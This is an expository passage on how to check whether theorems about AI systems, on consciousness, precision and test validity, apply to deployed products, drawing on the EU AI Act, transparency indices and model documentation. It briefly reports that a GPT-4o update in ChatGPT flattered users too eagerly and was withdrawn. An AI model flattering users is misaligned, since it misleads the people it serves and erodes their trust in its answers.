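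Researchers are also working on networks that change during use. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Hope, a Google prototype with parts that update at different speeds. In the article, IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart says companies rely on fixed weights because customers want a system that worked yesterday to work today. Dwarkesh's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* discusses the view that a context window long enough to hold six months of work could make weight updates unnecessary.

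| Engineering premise | Model in a long conversation | Product that saves notes | Model retrained between releases | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed in use | Met | Met | Met until the next release | Not met for the faster parts |
| The output depends only on the current input | Met | Met for the model, not met for the product | Met until the next release | Depends on whether changes outlast a conversation |

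Documents cannot settle any of the four philosophical premises.

Hoel has since accepted that the engineering premises may not stay true. In a footnote to a later paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026), he writes that developers could now add a minimal form of learning during use, which would automatically "invalidate" the proof. That paper makes the weaker claim that lookup tables have "minimal potential" for consciousness, and proposes redesigning AI systems to be more like them.

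### Illusionism and dualism

In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, the blogger jacktlab argues that Hoel assumes two established philosophical positions are false. *Illusionists* hold that nothing about experience remains to be explained once science has explained why people believe and report that they have it. *Interactionist dualists* hold that the mind is not physical but has physical effects.

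The blogger compares experience with temperature. Scientists found that the average energy of a gas's particles accounts for everything temperature does, such as making mercury expand, so it would be silly to ask whether they had found the real temperature or only the cause of the thermometer reading. If experience is likewise just whatever produces reports and combines information from the senses, a theory of those causes makes testable predictions, though Hoel would still call the theory trivial.

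For a dualist, the evidence could include more than inputs and outputs. If a mind were acting on a computer, bits might flip in ways that ordinary physics could not explain, while a lookup table with the same outputs might show no such flips.

Hoel replied that both positions are extreme and that neither supports the claim that language models are conscious. If consciousness is an illusion, he wrote, then language models are not conscious. If it is a separate thing that acts on matter, he argued, it could hardly act on a computer without disrupting the machine code. He cited an early version of Kleiner and Ludwig's work on computer chips for this last point.

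His reply to illusionists works only if they deny consciousness altogether. As jacktlab describes the position, some illusionists identify consciousness with a causal role, which a language model might have. The reply to dualists is stronger, but it replaces one proof with another that has its own premises. The blogger does not claim that current models are conscious, and puts the probability well under 50%.

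### A table larger than the galaxy

The table Hoel describes could never exist for a useful language model. In the post with the two multiplying chips, julianrdcosta works out its size for Pythia-12b, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048. There are 50,688²⁰⁴⁸ possible full-length inputs, or about 4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵. If the table stores an eight-byte probability for every possible next token after each input, it takes up about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, while the model itself takes up about 40 gigabytes.

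The blogger concludes that the comparison is undefined, because an inference requires observed behaviour and nobody can observe this table. Anyone who sees a system converse like a modern language model can also be sure that it has a more interesting internal structure than a lookup table.

*Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) proposes measuring consciousness by dividing the output a system produces over a given period by the information it has to store, so a system's size directly affects its score. A lookup table's score falls towards zero as its inputs get longer, while a compact model with the same output scores higher. Hoel's argument would rule out this measure because the measure gives different results for two systems with the same output.

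Hoel replied that a substitute does not have to be buildable. If physicists could define a machine that would disprove general relativity, he wrote, they would not defend the theory by saying the machine was too big. He added that the proof could use other substitutes, such as the wide network or the shortest program that produces the same outputs.

The wide network still has the problem of size if it needs a hidden unit for every possible input, as in one of Hoel's constructions. The shortest program avoids it, since it can be no longer than the model's own code and weights. But that program may work much as the model does, so both might be conscious for the same reason under some theory. Hoel would call that theory trivial because the outputs alone determine what the shortest program is. That doesn't follow, because the theory's prediction could still disagree with an experimenter's inference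 even though the outputs determine both. For example, the model and the shortest program might both lack the process the theory requires, while an experimenter infers from their conversation that both are conscious.

### Computer chips and dynamical relevance

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) base their engineering premise on how manufacturers design and test processors. Their theorem applies to anything that runs on such a processor, whether the product stores notes or updates its weights.

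The paper's main assumption is *dynamical relevance*, which means that a conscious system changes over time differently from how it would without consciousness. In the paper's example, a heavy box in the boot of a car is dynamically relevant to the car's motion because it affects how the car moves, but the colour of the seats is not.

Before producing a processor, manufacturers use simulations and formal proofs to check that its design will carry out the specified computation despite effects such as electrons leaking through thin layers. After production, they test the chips. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that these checks prevent or suppress anything that would change the computation.

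If consciousness had to change the computation, the theorem would follow at once, because the checks rule out such changes. In the harder case, consciousness changes how electrons move but leaves the computation the same. For this case, Kleiner and Ludwig also assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. Suppose a chip is conscious. If its electrons moved exactly as physics without consciousness predicts, it would carry out the same computation, so it would still be conscious. But dynamical relevance implies that no conscious system behaves exactly as that physics predicts. This is a contradiction, so the chip is not conscious.

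Kleiner and Ludwig say they do not establish dynamical relevance, but they give reasons to find it plausible. In many experiments, people press a button when they consciously see an image. If consciously seeing it made no difference to the button press, the experiment could not provide evidence about consciousness.

Their formal definition requires more than this. They prove that if consciousness makes a difference relative to a higher-level theory, such as one in neuroscience, it also makes a difference relative to the most basic theory, which for practical purposes they take to be quantum theory. A conscious brain would then have to depart from what quantum theory without consciousness predicts. The button experiment does not require such a departure, because a conscious experience might itself be a physical process that follows quantum theory.

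They also consider the objection that testing is imperfect. Real chips make errors, as we would expect from Fetzer's distinction between a program and a physical machine. They reply that these errors are probably mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. This is plausible, but manufacturers' test records alone could not confirm it.

| Premise | Kind | Mark |
|---|---|---|
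| The AI system runs on processors that the manufacturer has checked | Design | Met for ordinary commercial chips |
| The checks prevent or suppress all departures from the specified computation | Design | Met apart from occasional errors |
| Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation | Philosophical | Not a matter documents can settle |
| Consciousness is dynamically relevant | Philosophical | Not a matter documents can settle |

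The theorem also affects how much weight to give a chatbot's claim to be conscious. Consciousness could cause that claim only if it were dynamically relevant, and the theorem would then imply that the chatbot is not conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that even if an AI system were conscious, its consciousness could not be the reason it said so.

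## What documentation can and cannot show about a deployed system

Premise tables for commercial products often include "undisclosed" entries because companies choose how much of a design to publish. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice by requiring companies to document their general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots, agents and many other products. Some of the required information is relevant to the premises of theorems, but the public sees only a small part of it.

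### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as amended to July 2026, sets out three levels of access. A company must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, or to national authorities. It must also give less detailed information to downstream developers, who build the model into their own products, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Annex XI of the Act lists what the authorities can see, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what downstream developers must receive.

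| Information | AI Office | Downstream developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Context window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No | No |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Yes, with the number of data points | Yes | Summary only |
| Computation, training time and energy | Yes | No | No |

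For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires test results and, where applicable, a description of how the software components fit together. That description could show whether a theorem about a model also covers the system around it, but the authorities must keep it confidential.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form puts the items from both annexes in one document and marks who may receive each. Companies that sign the Code agree to update the form when the model changes and to keep old versions for ten years, so an investigator could check what a company had recorded earlier.

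Neither annex explicitly mentions the number of layers or the numerical precision. A company could truthfully describe the architecture as "a transformer" with a given number of parameters, but that description would not be enough to check most of the premises in the theorems about circuits.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two levels if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose systemic risk. All open-source models must still provide the public summary, as the European Commission states in the notice accompanying its template.

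The template has sections on the model, the data sources and data processing. For text, a company reports the amount of training data in one of three bands: below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. Llama 1 and Llama 2 would both fall in the middle band. The company must also name large public datasets, list the internet domains that supplied the most text, and say whether it used synthetic data. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that licensed data need less detail.

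Such a summary can confirm that a model learned from generated text, which is one premise of the theorems on model collapse. It does not show how often training drew on each older corpus. It also does not show how many sequences contain a particular person's phone number, which one would need to know to apply VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. The template was designed for a different purpose, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as making training data more transparent and helping people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

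### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documentation, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 7 August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that a research group in Dublin had searched for public summaries, found 39, and thought that about 20 models still lacked one.

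The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

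These requests can produce documents, but they don't ensure that the documents are accurate. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the training content, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The letter urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results.

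The Commission seems to accept part of this criticism. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is preparing secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying only on what companies tell it. A company's answer to the AI Office is probably better evidence than a press release, because the company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, but outsiders cannot normally read these answers.

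### What companies disclose voluntarily

The best public survey of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 of the 23 companies contacted on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

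The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 was the highest score in any year. The 2024 and 2025 means are hard to compare because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 mean would be about 49.

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. According to the Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

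For checking a proof's premises, the total score matters less than the indicators on architecture, the precision of the model customers receive, intermediate tokens, version changes, data retention, and the size and sources of the training data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the four indicators about the model itself. They may still have published some of these details, because a company gets the point for basic properties only if it discloses all of them, including size and architecture.

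The Index measures whether a company has answered a question. A false answer with enough detail could earn the same point as a true one, so a high score does not prove that the answers are correct.

### An open model and a closed product

A *model card* briefly describes a model, usually with its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A *system card* is longer and covers a model or product, focusing on risks and safety tests. Both are the developer's own account. A configuration file is different because software reads it to build the network. If it gave the wrong number of layers, the weights would usually fail to load properly.

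The table compares two systems on eight questions: Qwen3.5, an open-weight family that Alibaba released in 2026, and o3, a closed model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The answers for Qwen3.5 come from the Hugging Face copy of one text model's configuration file, and those for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and developer documentation. OpenAI has since released newer models, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as the OpenAI model the Index assessed.

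| Question | Qwen3.5 text model | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 (file) | Missing |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit for part of the recurrent computation (file); an operator can change the format of the weights | Missing |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens (file) | 200,000 tokens (developer's word) |
| Intermediate tokens | The operator decides | Yes, but users see at most a summary (developer's word) |
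| Tools | The operator decides | Web search, Python and others in ChatGPT (developer's word) |
| Memory between conversations | The operator decides | Available in ChatGPT (developer's word) |
| Weight updates | None in a downloaded copy unless somebody retrains it | Dated versions for developers (developer's word) |
| Data retention | The operator decides | Published policy (developer's word) |

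Qwen's file describes a network in detail but leaves the product up to whoever runs it, while OpenAI's documents describe what users can do with o3 and omit the network. None of the answers for o3 comes from anything an outsider can inspect, though Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI with disclosing its retention policy.

Gaps in documentation matter less for showing that a theorem does not apply to a system than for applying it, because good evidence against one premise is enough to rule the theorem out, while applying it requires evidence for every premise. For example, the circuit theorem covers transformers that answer without intermediate tokens. OpenAI describes o3 as a reasoning model, which is enough to put it outside that theorem even though the number of layers is secret.

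### How a true document can mislead

A document can describe a model correctly and still give a false impression of the product. A company may store or run a model at lower precision than the published version to save money. When attention is spread evenly, an 8-bit format rounds the attention weights to zero on much shorter texts than a 16-bit format does. If a host switched the attention arithmetic from 16 bits to 8, the model card would still be true of the original, but the premise of logarithmic precision would become doubtful for the product. A host can also shorten the context window, hide or add tools, and keep notes between conversations.

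One product name may also cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. A routed product's average score can be far from its score on either route. In Lee's test with two swaps, Qwen3.8-27B nearly always failed without visible reasoning and nearly always succeeded with it, so a product that sent half its requests each way would get about 50% right. A premise about intermediate tokens would hold for some requests and fail for others, and the user might not know which.

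A deployed model can also change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, decided that the new version was too eager to flatter users, and withdrew it within days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a test from that week might not apply a week later. A change log helps only if the company records small updates as well as big releases.

Finally, code can differ from its description. For example, developers have shuffled training batches but reported the privacy guarantee for Poisson sampling. This can happen without dishonesty, since the people who write the paper may not have written the data loader. Even a configuration file leaves some settings to the code that reads it, such as the range of β in Qwen3.5's recurrent layers.

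### Better evidence than a description

Different kinds of evidence settle different premises, so no single ranking works for all of them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the code that runs them | The design, the arithmetic and the output for any input one can afford to run | How the developer trained the model, and what a host has changed |
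| Training code, data and logs | How training drew batches and reused old data | Whether the records are complete |
| An outside audit of the running service | Whether the product matches its documents on the day of the audit | Later changes |
| Tests of behaviour | Whether a limit appears on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and the cause of any failure |

Released weights are excellent evidence about a model's design. Anyone can count the layers, and can check that two copies are identical by comparing their hashes (short codes that change if the file changes). But a matching hash on a download site does not prove that the company's own chatbot uses the same file. To check that, an auditor needs access to the company's servers, or must at least compare the chatbot's outputs with the public copy's under the same settings. A systematic difference would show that something differs between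 the two. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since different versions can give the same answers to a small set of questions.

Outside audits also depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor with the training logs could settle the question about batches that Annamalai's group answered by reading code, but one who can only send prompts to the finished model could not. That auditor could still disprove a claimed guarantee with a successful privacy attack.

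Tests can examine the conclusion directly. If someone claims that a chatbot cannot track 1,000 room swaps, giving it some lists of swaps is quicker than finding out how many layers it has. But people have to choose the lists, and a model may have seen published test questions during training. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

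### Tests have premises as well

Developers usually hold back part of their data and use the system's error on that part to estimate its error after deployment. This method is sound if the held-back cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Nickel (2024) proves in *No free delivery service* that it can fail badly otherwise, and applies the result to product recommendation and question answering.

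A film recommender may work from a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film. It has to predict the missing entries, which are most of the table. People choose what to watch, so popular films have many ratings and obscure ones have few. A test on held-back ratings covers only films that people chose to rate, so it may give little information about how well the system predicts the missing ratings.

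Suppose each film has two numbers, one for action and one for romance. Each user has two weights, and a rating is the inner product of the two pairs, so the table of ratings has rank 2. One user has rated only one film, whose numbers are (1, 1), and gave it a 4. Her weights could be (4, 0) or (0, 4). For a (1, 0) film, the first pair of weights predicts a rating of 4 and the second a rating of 0. No test on her one rating can decide between them. Her rating of a film with a different ratio of action to romance would determine both weights.

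In a table of rank k, each user and each film needs at least k ratings, and those ratings must involve other users and films that also have enough ratings. To check this, one repeatedly deletes every user and film with fewer than k ratings until all that remain have at least k. The remainder is called the *k-core*.

Nickel proves that if any user or film is outside the k-core, no estimate of the average error over the whole table is reliable. Formally, if every table of rank k or less that fits the known ratings is equally likely to be the true one, the probability that the estimate is within any fixed distance of the true error is zero. This includes estimates that reweight the known ratings to correct for popularity, because reweighting cannot supply ratings that nobody gave.

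The number of ratings per user often follows a power law, in which a few users rate many items and most rate few. With parameters that match Book Crossing, a collection of book ratings, the share of users with at least k ratings is (8/k)^2.38 for k ≥ 8. Valid testing is therefore possible for at most 58.8% of users if the table has rank 10, 11.3% if it has rank 20, and 0.2% if it has rank 100.

Nickel also fitted 100 tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings. All of them matched the known ratings almost exactly, but they disagreed about the missing ones, typically by between 23% and 49% of the full range, depending on which two tables were compared. The problem also varied between groups. With a rank of 60, testing could be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

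Collecting more data of the same kind helps only slowly. In an example with 10 million items, Nickel calculates that getting one more observation of a randomly picked item would take at least 2 × 10²¹ further observations on average. A small hand-made benchmark has the opposite problem, since more than 9.9 million of those items would have fewer than 100 observations each.

How much this matters for a real system depends on premises similar to those of the no-free-lunch theorems. Nickel allows for some structure in the world, which makes the result more relevant than Wolpert's, but still treats all tables that fit as equally likely. (Strictly, no such uniform probability exists if ratings can be any number, and Nickel deals with bounded ratings separately.) Someone with good reason to think that tastes vary smoothly, or that most people resemble some well-documented group, could rule out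 many of the 100 tables. That reason has to come from something other than the held-out ratings.

The theorem also concerns accuracy over every possible pair of user and film. Nickel accepts that testing remains valid for the distribution that produced the data. If a company only wants to know how well its recommender works on the kinds of films people already choose, testing it on held-back ratings may be enough. Language models have a similar gap between the questions that appear often on the web and all the questions someone might ask.

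A company can estimate the error rate in ordinary use by testing a random sample of the requests its product receives. If it tests 299 requests and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in 95% of such samples. But if only one request in 10,000 is a long calculation of the kind a theorem is about, there is a 97% chance that the sample contains none. The test would then support a claim about ordinary use but not about the theorem's hard cases. To test those, the company has to collect them deliberately and report the results separately.

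### A procedure for checking a premise

The order of the steps matters because a reader can easily waste time on a company's documents before finding out that they could not have contained the answer.

1. **Write out the theorem.** List its premises and the exact definition of its key term. Include assumptions so ordinary that the proof may not state them, such as correct addition. Note whether the conclusion concerns every input, some input or an average.
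2. **Fix the system.** Record the product's name, version, date and settings, and whether the claim is about the model or everything the user reaches. If a router is involved, treat each route as a separate system.
3. **Decide what could settle each premise.** A design premise needs code or a configuration file, a training-data premise needs data records, and a premise about users' requests needs a sample of them. If a premise is philosophical or an open mathematical question, mark it as one that documents cannot settle and do not search for it in a system card.
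4. **Start with the premise most likely to fail.** For chatbots, this is often the absence of tools or intermediate tokens. One well-documented failure is enough to show that the theorem does not cover the system, and the remaining rows can wait.
5. **Use the most direct evidence available.** Prefer the running code to a configuration file, and the file to a description. Write down who supplied each answer and when, and whether anyone else has checked it.
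6. **Look for changes between the model and the user.** Check the precision, the usable context window, search, memory, filters and later training. Mark the premise "undisclosed" if the record runs out, even if a particular answer seems likely.
7. **Apply the theorem only if every premise holds.** Then work out what it implies at the sizes people use, because an asymptotic or worst-case result may imply nothing about them.
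8. **If a premise fails or remains unknown, test for the limit itself.** State how the test cases were chosen and which cases they represent. Repeat the check when the company changes the system.
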